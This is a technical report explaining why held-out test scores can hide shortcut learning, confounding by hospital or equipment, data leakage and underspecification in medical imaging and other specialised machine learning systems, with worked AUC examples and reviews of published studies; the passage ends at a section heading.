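# Bias and Hidden Failure Modes in Specialised Machine Learning Systems

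## What a test score shows about a specialised system

Developers train or tune a specialised machine learning system for one kind of task and judge it by its score on that task. Some of these systems look for disease on X-rays, while others grade surgeons from video of their operations or search for proofs of mathematical statements. The developers collect examples, and a training procedure, rather than a person, finds a rule that fits them. That rule can differ greatly from the one the developers had in mind and still agree with it on almost every example they check. The system then has a fault that its score does not reveal and that appears later, in another hospital or with an unusual patient.

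### Training and the held-out test

To build a system that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays, developers gather thousands of images and label each one "diseased" or "healthy", perhaps from a radiologist's report. The model is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. It turns an image into a score, which is higher when disease is more likely. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time until most diseased images get high scores and most healthy ones get low scores.

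A model with enough adjustable numbers can more or less memorise its training images, so its performance on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. Developers therefore shuffle their images before training and set some aside, say a fifth, as a held-out test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the spread of this practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency. In the late 1980s, after years of grand promises from AI researchers, DARPA began to favour concrete problems with public training data and to measure performance on data that entrants had not seen.

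The logic is that of an opinion poll. Let $f$ be the model, $x_i$ a test image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ the error on one image (for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). The test gives the average error over $n$ images,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

and this serves as an estimate of $R(f)$, the average error on an unlimited supply of images from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that together make the estimate a good one: the test images had no influence on the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them.

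A system can score well on test data from the same source as its training data without learning the intended rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new test images with the same pattern, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned only position. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed the original test, so no amount of testing on that data could have distinguished between them.

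A random split puts every regularity in the collection, meaningful or accidental, into the training and test sets in about the same proportion. This makes the test set a fair sample of the collection, but it also means the test set cannot reveal when a model relies on an accidental regularity. Ten times as many images from the same source would give a tighter estimate of $R(f)$ but would not reveal this either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with the same held-out performance often behave very differently in real-world settings, even when they share the same training data and specification.

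### Sensitivity, specificity, NPV and AUC

Medical systems rarely report a plain error rate, because missing a disease and raising a false alarm are different mistakes. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through the usual measures on ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. If doctors treat a probability of 10% or more as "high risk", ADNEX puts 578 women in that group, 414 of them with a malignant tumour. It puts the other 316 at low risk, and 20 of those have a malignant tumour after all. Four measures follow from these counts:

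- Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the system flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy patients (here, those with a benign tumour) whom it clears: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease: 414 of 578, or 72%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared patients who do not have it: 296 of 316, or 94%.

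Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a system is right about ill patients and healthy patients, respectively, but the doctor does not yet know which group a patient belongs to. Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of "healthy" answers that are right, is more useful at the bedside because the doctor already has the system's answer. However, NPV depends heavily on how common the disease is. If 2% of patients are ill, a system that always answers "healthy" has an NPV of 98% and the same accuracy, which is the share of all answers that are right.

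All of these figures depend on the 10% threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not, because the curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a random diseased patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking; ADNEX reached 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUC against critics who think it misleading for rare diseases, but they add that no AUC value can serve as a cutoff for calling a model useful.

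### A rule that reads the hospital

Suppose hospital A sends a developer 1,000 images, 400 of them from diseased patients, and hospital B sends 1,000, 20 of them from diseased patients. The images carry some trace of their origin, perhaps the look of a particular scanner. The system has learned to detect only that trace, so it labels every image from A as diseased and every image from B as not diseased.

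| | Both hospitals | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased / healthy | 420 / 1,580 | 400 / 600 | 20 / 980 |
| Sensitivity | 400/420 = 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Specificity | 980/1,580 = 62% | 0% | 100% |
| NPV | 980/1,000 = 98% | none (the rule clears nobody) | 98% |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The AUC takes a little more work. There are 420 × 1,580 = 663,600 ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one. In 400 × 980 = 392,000 of these pairs the diseased patient is from A and the healthy one from B, and the rule ranks them correctly. In 20 × 600 = 12,000 it is the other way round and the rule gets them wrong. The remaining 259,600 pairs come from a single hospital, so both patients get the same score and the pair counts as half. That gives

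$$\text{AUC} = \frac{392{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 259{,}600}{663{,}600} \approx 0.79.$$

Inside either hospital every pair is a tie, and the AUC is 0.5.

The sensitivity and specificity of this rule are almost the same as those of ADNEX at its 10% threshold. ADNEX has a much better AUC, and nothing suggests that it works this way, but a reader who had only the two percentages could not tell a clinical model from a rule that ignores the patient. The rule is also useless to doctors. It flags every patient at A, so it can't help a doctor there find the ones who are ill, and it misses all twenty ill patients at B.

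A random split does not help. If the developer holds out a fifth of the images, the test set contains about 80 diseased and 120 healthy patients from A, and about 4 diseased and 196 healthy patients from B, so every figure comes out about the same.

Real systems usually have some skill, which makes a reliance on hospital differences harder to notice. A system might have an AUC of 0.70 inside each hospital but also score every image from A above every image from B. Replacing the ½ in the formula with 0.70 gives a pooled AUC of 0.86. This makes a mediocre system look good, because 61% of the pairs compare patients from different hospitals. The same thing happens with real images. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUC of 0.945 on American and British mammograms together, against 0.838 and 0.892 on each set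 alone.

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in pooled data weakens, disappears or reverses within subgroups. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a synthetic mapping example, where position along one axis has an AUC of about 0.7 over a whole region but about 0.5 in each half. For multicentre medical studies, Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2019), in *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization*, recommend computing the AUC within each centre and then averaging, with each centre weighted by its share of the diseased patients. For the two hospitals, this gives (400/420) × 0.5 + (20/420) × 0.5 = 0.5, which correctly rates the rule as no better than chance.

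### Confounders, artefacts, leakage and bias

The hospital in this example is a confounder, a factor linked to both the input and the label that makes them correlate. Hospital A's scanner gives its images a certain look, and A's patients are more often ill, so the look correlates with illness although neither causes the other.

The resulting correlation is spurious. In statistics, the word means non-causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, explain that such a correlation arises by chance or through a third variable, and *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, gives much the same definition. Bell and Wang's example shows why this definition is a little too strict for judging a system. The phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between the two is spurious, yet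 one could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness. Very few of the machine learning papers they reviewed relied on a causal definition. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, differs from what a human would use, or does social harm. Failure on new data matters most for reading a test score, so a workable definition of a spurious correlation is a link between a signal and the label that holds in the collected data but need not hold where the system is used. The hospital rule meets this definition even if the system is used only in hospitals A and B, because its users always work inside one hospital, where the link disappears.

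A dataset artefact is a regularity that comes from how people collected, labelled or wrote the data. In the example, the gap between 40% and 2% is an artefact if A sent only images that its doctors already found suspicious, while B sent routine screening images. If A is instead a specialist hospital with sicker patients, the gap reflects a real difference between patients, but the hospital still confounds the result. The images and labels may look identical in both cases. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that correlations that matter for a task may be indistinguishable, in the training data, from those that selection produced.

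Data leakage is a different fault, in which information that would not be available in real use reaches the model during training or testing. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, cite a model that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Less obvious cases include duplicate records, or images of the same patient, that appear in both the training and test sets. Their survey found errors affecting 329 papers across 17 fields, with leakage in every field. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly than this report does and include test data from the wrong population, so confounding by hospital would count. The distinction is useful in practice because a developer can fix leakage by deleting a column or splitting the data by patient, whereas a model can still rely on the hospital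 rule after a clean split.

Writers often confuse two senses of "bias". The first is systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), from the US standards institute NIST, contrasts this with random error, which balances out on average. The second is error that affects groups of people unequally, which is the concern of discrimination law. A system that overestimated every child's bone age by six months would be biased only in the first sense. One that overestimated bone age for girls and underestimated it for boys by the same amount could have an average error of zero and still be biased in the second sense.

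Medical regulators need both senses of bias, systematic error and unequal results across groups. Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) quotes the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) description of bias as a tendency to give incorrect results "in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way", for all or a subset of the intended patients. The draft guidance, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), also asks for evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, illustrates the guidance with a model fitted too closely to the images of one scanner or clinic, and with data that under-represents some groups. The hospital rule is biased in both senses, because its errors all follow from one fixed mistake, and the missed diagnoses are all among B's patients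 while the 600 false alarms are all among A's.

### What a test rules out

The rule scored 0.79 without leakage or memorisation, and 2,000 images make luck an unlikely explanation. Interpreting a good score therefore means asking which other explanations the test has ruled out. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the underlying logic as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$. The inference that the system will do about as well on further images from sources A and B, in the same proportions, needs only the conditions for a sound held-out test. The inference that the system recognises the disease also needs the assumption that no other signal could have produced the score, and the held-out test provides no evidence for that assumption.

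Scoring each hospital separately rules out the hospital itself as the explanation for a high score, but not factors that vary within a hospital, such as a second scanner that staff use mainly for the sickest patients. External validation, which means testing on data from an institution or source that supplied no training data, is a stricter test. At a third hospital, the rule "from A means diseased" would label every patient healthy, and its AUC would be 0.5.

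However, a lower score on external data may mean that the system relied on something specific to its original setting, or only that the new cases are harder. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by imitating the original procedure. Established models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, although their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had gathered the images.

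A high score on new data is reassuring only if those data lack the coincidental correlation found in the training data. If the external set pooled two more hospitals, and the one with the same make of scanner as hospital A also had the sicker patients, a rule based on the look of the scanner would pass again. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found a similar problem in systems that answer questions about a text. The researchers trained new models on datasets that earlier work had used as independent tests, then checked those models for seven known shortcuts, which are rules that score well by using a signal other than the one the task is about. Even two of the less affected datasets produced models with a significant reliance on three and four of the shortcuts, respectively.

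## Shortcuts and why training finds them

The hospital rule and the star-and-moon network both do well on a held-out test by using a signal unrelated to the task. Geirhos and colleagues call such rules shortcuts and distinguish them from other decision rules by where they fail. Most possible rules fail even on the training data, and others fit the training data but fail on a held-out test set from the same source. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data that differ systematically from that source, where the intended rule still works.

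Let $R_P(f)$ be the average error of rule $f$ on the original source and $R_Q(f)$ its error on the different data, and let $f^*$ be the intended rule. Then $f$ is a shortcut if

$$R_P(f)\ \text{is low},\qquad R_Q(f)\ \text{is high},\qquad R_Q(f^*)\ \text{is low}.$$

The last condition makes $Q$ a fair test, because it requires that the intended rule could have passed it. People must judge which rule counts as intended, because the data alone do not determine this.

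These conditions still cover a case that few people would call a shortcut. A pneumonia system might correctly rely on the lungs but fail on children because its training images showed only adults. To exclude this case, the definition must also require that the rule use a signal other than the one the task is about. A shortcut is then a rule that exploits a spurious correlation in the data.

The best-known example is Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited him in the early 1900s, and a commission of 13 people concluded in 1904 that no trick was involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what Hans could see and what the questioner knew. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not, and he also failed when the questioner did not know the answer.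 He had been tapping until the questioner's posture and face relaxed. More ordinary questions would never have revealed this, because the questioner normally knew the answer and stood in view. Critics pointed out a gap in Pfungst's evidence, since he never managed to make Hans give chosen wrong answers by acting out false cues.

### Overfitting, shifted data and wrong labels

Overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, leads to a poor score on the held-out set. A shortcut works on the held-out set as well as the training set, so the score does not reveal it.

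Distribution shift is a change in the data, whereas a shortcut is a property of the model, and either can occur without the other. Blurrier images can lower the score of a system that uses the right signal. A system can also rely on a shortcut for years without anyone noticing if the signal it uses continues to accompany the right one.

Label error means that some of the labels are wrong. If radiologists tend to overlook one kind of small fracture, a model trained on their reports will learn to overlook it too, and its misses will be scored as correct on a test set with the same wrong labels. A second reading by better radiologists would correct these labels. In the star-and-moon pictures, every label was already right, so relabelling would not fix the problem, which was the positions of the stars.

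### Encoded, used and harmful

Claims about shortcuts in medical systems often fail to distinguish whether a model encodes a signal, whether it uses the signal, and whether that use causes harm.

A typical network for reading X-rays turns the image into a list of numbers, called features. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a disease score. If researchers can train a small additional model to work out a patient's sex from the features, the network encodes sex. Suppose there are only two features, one for cloudiness in the lungs ($h_1$) and one for sex ($h_2$), and the score is $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, the network still encodes sex, but $h_2$ has no effect on the score.

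*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) makes this point about real networks, where individual features have no readable meaning and nobody can look up the relevant weight. In the journal version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues still say it is unclear how to establish that a model uses what it encodes.

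Medical imaging models commonly encode demographic information. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports significant information about age, race and sex in the features of disease models for chest X-rays, eyes and skin, and links it to unequal performance across groups. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that one chest X-ray model, RAD-DINO, encoded sex almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and also encoded age (AUC 0.90). Yet how strongly a model encoded a patient's characteristics did not predict how vulnerable that patient was to a leak of private information. Across 72 comparisons on one large dataset, the correlation never exceeded 0.035 in either direction. This result concerns privacy, not diagnosis, but it is a reason not to infer harm from encoding alone.

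A model can also use demographic information without causing harm. Many diseases become more common with age, so a model that takes age into account may simply be more accurate. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) criticises earlier audits for measuring what models encode, or how performance varies across groups, without asking whether the disease prediction uses demographic information and whether that use reflects a shortcut or shared biology. Performance can also differ between groups for reasons other than a shortcut. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, found such cases among radiology and dermatology models. An audit therefore needs separate evidence that a model encodes demographic information, that it uses that information, and that the use causes harm.

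### When the best rule is a shortcut

It is tempting to blame shortcuts on sloppy training, but perfect training can produce one. Suppose half the patients in a dataset are ill. A genuine sign of the disease gives the right answer for 90% of patients, and an accompanying signal, such as a mark that one clinic adds to its images, gives the right answer for 95%. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the errors of the two signals are independent. Out of 1,000 patients:

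| Genuine signal | Accompanying signal | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 855 |
| wrong | right | 95 |
| right | wrong | 45 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 |

Write $g = +1$ if the genuine signal points to illness and $g = -1$ if it points to health, and define $a$ in the same way for the accompanying signal. Because the classes are equal and the errors independent, Bayes' rule makes the log-odds of illness a simple sum:

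$$\ln\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid g,a)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid g,a)} = g\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} + a\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.20\,g + 2.94\,a.$$

When the signals disagree, the larger weight determines the sign. The best possible yes-or-no rule therefore always gives the same answer as the accompanying signal and is right for 950 patients in 1,000. The genuine signal affects only the confidence of that answer, which is 99% when the signals agree and 68% when they disagree.

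The system's accuracy falls to 50% at a clinic where the mark appears at random, although a rule based on the genuine signal alone would still be right 90% of the time. The AUC falls less, from 0.99 to 0.70, because among patients with the same mark the genuine signal still ranks most ill patients above most healthy ones. A system with a modest AUC at a new hospital can therefore give yes-or-no answers that are no better than chance.

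The problem comes from the data, which contain the link, and from the objective, which measures only the average error on those data. Better optimisation or more images from the same clinics would not fix it. A developer who obtained the 90% rule would probably discard it because its test score would be lower.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* uses the term "structural failure" for cases where the rule people want cannot achieve the best score on data from the training source. Its example is a skin-cancer system that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, in which case the rule with the best test score has to use the ink.

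### When training favours the easier signal

The accompanying signal in that calculation was the better predictor, but training can also settle on a worse one if it is easier to learn. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset to test this. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first was an easy signal, mostly positive for one class and mostly negative for the other, so a single cut at zero gave the right class 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 was a perfect predictor but harder to use, because the two classes alternated along it in seven bands, so separating them took six cuts.

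Networks trained on the 49 harder numbers alone reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers included the easy number, networks of six different sizes scored only 94% to 95% on held-out data from the same source, and a search over learning rates and other training settings did not fix this. When the researchers randomised the easy number, accuracy fell to about 50%.

The same team placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks got every answer right using only the digit, and randomly swapping the photographs did not change their output. The photographs were also useful for the task, since one of the networks reached 95.4% when trained on them without the digits.

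Researchers call this tendency to learn simple rules simplicity bias. It often helps, because a simple rule is less likely to be a memorised list of examples. It is less certain how far the extreme version applies to real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that demonstrations of it rely on partly artificial datasets, since the field lacks a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues themselves only hypothesise that the spurious signals in real data are the simple ones.

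*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the ambiguous term "simple" with two measurable properties of a signal. Predictivity is how reliably the signal indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers embedded two signals in lists of 100 numbers. One was right 90% of the time and the other 85%, but they amplified the less predictive signal 64 times as much as the other. Amplification adds no information, so it leaves the best possible rule unchanged. That rule uses both signals, because together they predict better than either alone, so the researchers counted only reliance on the less predictive signal beyond what the best rule would use. They found a clear excess, which grew as they added layers to the network.

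Networks with purely linear units showed little of this bias. For a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and are standard in image models, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate condition. The network is more sensitive to signal 1 than to signal 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2,$$

where $a$ is a signal's amplification and $\mu$ is a number that rises with its predictivity (1.04 for a signal that is right 85% of the time, 1.28 for 90%). Taken literally, the weaker signal would win with only 1.24 times the amplification of the stronger one. The derivation involves several approximations, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but it does show that availability can outweigh predictivity.

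Size has a similar effect in pictures. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, a standard image network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. A scanner leaves a texture across the whole X-ray, while an early tumour may cover only a tiny part of it. Signals that identify the hospital may therefore be among the more available ones, though Hermann and colleagues did not test medical images.

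### How an easy signal crowds out a harder one

Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change would reduce the current error. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved what this implies in a simple case. Each example is a list of $d$ entries, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third entry equals the label in all but a small share $\lambda$ of the examples.

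The third entry correlates with the label by itself, so its weight grows exponentially from the start. The weights for the true rule also grow, but they get a much smaller initial push. The network soon classifies nearly all the examples correctly and with confidence. Such examples contribute almost nothing to further training, so the network almost stops learning the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, after about as much training as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut, it is right on almost every example where the third entry matches the label and wrong on almost all the others.

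The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare as $d$ grows. With a fixed share of exceptions, the researchers' simulations show the true rule emerging later in a separate group of neurons, while the shortcut also remains. In a simplified version with one neuron, the shortcut's contribution to the output first settles at $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. For $\lambda = 0.05$ this is 2.94, the same weight as in the calculation above. The true rule then grows at the rate

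$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. Fewer exceptions mean a higher score for the shortcut and about a third of the speed for its replacement.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from a similar mechanism. Once the examples that fit the shortcut contribute little to training, most of the remaining signal comes from the exceptions, which can be enough for sufficiently capable models to get past the shortcut. In both accounts, the outcome depends on the exceptions. If a dataset contains almost no ill patients without the accompanying mark, it has almost no examples that could correct the shortcut.

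The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections wherever the rule is unsure or wrong. The first is a fixed cost of $L$ bits, and the second adds an average of $D$ bits for each of $N$ examples, so the total is $L + N D$. Training should switch from a cheap shortcut to a more complex and accurate rule when

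$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

Suppose the intended rule is always right but takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut that is right 95% of the time. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the switch to the intended rule comes at roughly 35,000 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the switch comes at about 124,000.

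Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a small watermark, both linked to the label. The points at which real networks switched between signals correlated at 0.976 with the predicted points. With more data, networks moved from colour to the shape of the digit, the intended signal. In a second set-up, more data moved them from shape to memorised watermarks, which were harder to learn but predicted the label better.

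The theory assumes that each rule uses a single kind of signal, which is rarely true of real tasks. Still, it suggests a limit to the common advice to collect more data. More images from the same hospitals can lead a model to drop a crude shortcut, but adding even more can lead it to learn subtle traces of each hospital.

### Many rules with the same score

In the two-signal calculation, every well-trained model would end up with the same fault. Underspecification is a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many models with about equally good held-out scores, and arbitrary details decide which one it returns.

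A simple epidemic forecast shows how this happens. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how long an infection lasts. A rate of 0.2 per day could come from $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ days or from $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 5$ days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but in the standard model about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 15% with the second.

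*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports the same thing in trained networks. The researchers trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

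They also trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting point of the final stage of training. The copies differed more in AUC on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Scores vary more on small samples, and there were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that sample size did not explain the difference ($p = 0.007$).

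This kind of experiment shows that a successful trial of one copy at a new hospital is weak evidence about another copy, even if a developer trained both on the same data with the same code. It does not identify which signals the copies rely on.

### From a high score to competence

With these results in hand, the argument that a high score does not show competence can be set out in full:

1. A held-out score measures how often a system agrees with the labels on data from one source.
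2. In that source, some rule that does not use the intended signal agrees with the labels about as often as the intended rule does, or more often.
3. Training favours rules that fit the labels and are easy to learn, which gives the intended rule no reliable advantage.
4. Competence at the task includes giving right answers when the accompanying signals are missing or misleading.
5. A high held-out score therefore does not show that the system is competent.

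The first premise only restates what the test does. The second must be checked for each dataset, and it can be false if the developers have broken the accompanying links. The argument depends heavily on the third, because if training reliably found the intended rule whenever one existed, a high score would be good evidence of competence even if the second premise were true. The clearest evidence for the third premise comes from artificial data. Experiments with more natural images provide some support. When Hermann and colleagues trained a network to classify birds, it relied on the background more than a statistically optimal classifier would. The conclusion is also limited, since a system with a high score may well be competent.

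Geirhos and colleagues recommend against crediting a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning would adequately explain the result. They adapt this rule from Morgan's Canon in animal psychology. It is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, but it is not evidence that the shortcut explanation is true.

One objection to the fourth premise is that a signal that predicts disease is useful whatever its cause. Clinicians use context all the time. A doctor who knows that a patient came from a specialist clinic rightly treats illness as more likely before looking at the scan. If the accompanying signal in the calculation stayed 95% reliable, a hospital that used only the genuine signal would misdiagnose 50 more patients in every 1,000.

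This is correct, and it shows that using a non-causal signal is not always a mistake. But it depends on the link staying in place, and people seem to cope better than networks when the link breaks. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognised objects faster in their expected surroundings, but removing those surroundings reduced people's accuracy much less than that of networks.

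A doctor who uses context, unlike a system, also knows which facts have already been counted. Suppose that, in the calculation, the accompanying signal is the patient's clinic and points to illness, while the genuine signal points to health. The correct log-odds are 2.94 − 2.20, which gives a 68% chance of illness. A doctor who thinks the system judged only the image will add the clinic's 2.94 again and arrive at 98%. The double counting is even plainer with the ink marks, because the system returns the doctor's own suspicion as if it were a second opinion. Context is safe to use in such a system only if its link to illness holds wherever the system runs and doctors know that the score already includes it.

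## Hospital and equipment signals in medical images

Something close to the invented rule that uses only the hospital also occurs in real data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency. They then tested the networks on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

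The three collections held 158,323 images. The share with a pneumonia label was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues give two likely reasons for the gap. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software for Mount Sinai also counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

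A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images gave these results on images it had not seen:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network's AUC of 0.931 was high because the test set pooled patients from the two hospitals that supplied its training data, which had different pneumonia rates. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set by ignoring the images and ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. Within either hospital alone, the network scored no higher than 0.805, so the fall to 0.815 at an unfamiliar hospital does not show that it performed worse there.

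Counting pairs, as in the two-hospital example, explains almost all of the rest. Given the pneumonia rates, about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test set match an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. If the network ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and kept its modest skill within each hospital, the pooled AUC would be about 0.93, which is what the researchers measured.

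Mount Sinai's patients may simply have been sicker, with more obvious pneumonia, so this arithmetic doesn't settle the matter. A second experiment comes closer. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall pneumonia rate but a different split between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
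|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The score on the two training hospitals rose regardless of which one had more pneumonia. Sicker patients at Mount Sinai can't explain the rise in the last two rows, where nearly all the pneumonia was at NIH. The apparent harm in Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals overlap.

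A neural network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. The researchers also divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have hidden the source.

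The same problem occurred within Mount Sinai. A network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images afterwards. A system can therefore be confounded even when a hospital trains it on its own patients for its own use.

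### Ink on the skin and beer in the knee

Equipment is only one source of such signals. The earlier example of a skin-cancer system that relied on doctors' ink marks has experimental support. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, the network rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when they had markings beside them, and its specificity fell significantly.

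Researchers knew to suspect ink. When they don't know which signal to suspect, they can use a negative control, which tests whether the network can predict something that the image cannot plausibly show. If it can, it must be using some other signal.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from a large American study of arthritis, and Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* puts their number at more than 25,000. A later commentary, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, calls the networks' accuracy moderate. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, attributes such results to confounders such as X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. A network could also learn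 the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers tried to block one signal, the networks used another, so the attempts brought only marginal improvement.

The control is imperfect because bones and soft tissue may reflect a patient's age, sex or weight, all of which are related to diet, so some of the success could come from real anatomy. The experiment also gives little evidence of how far an arthritis system trained on the same images would rely on the equipment, because arthritis, unlike beer drinking, has visible signs of its own. It does show that the images contain usable signals that no radiologist would think to look for, and that a model can learn them through ordinary training.

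### How a laboratory leaves its mark on a slide

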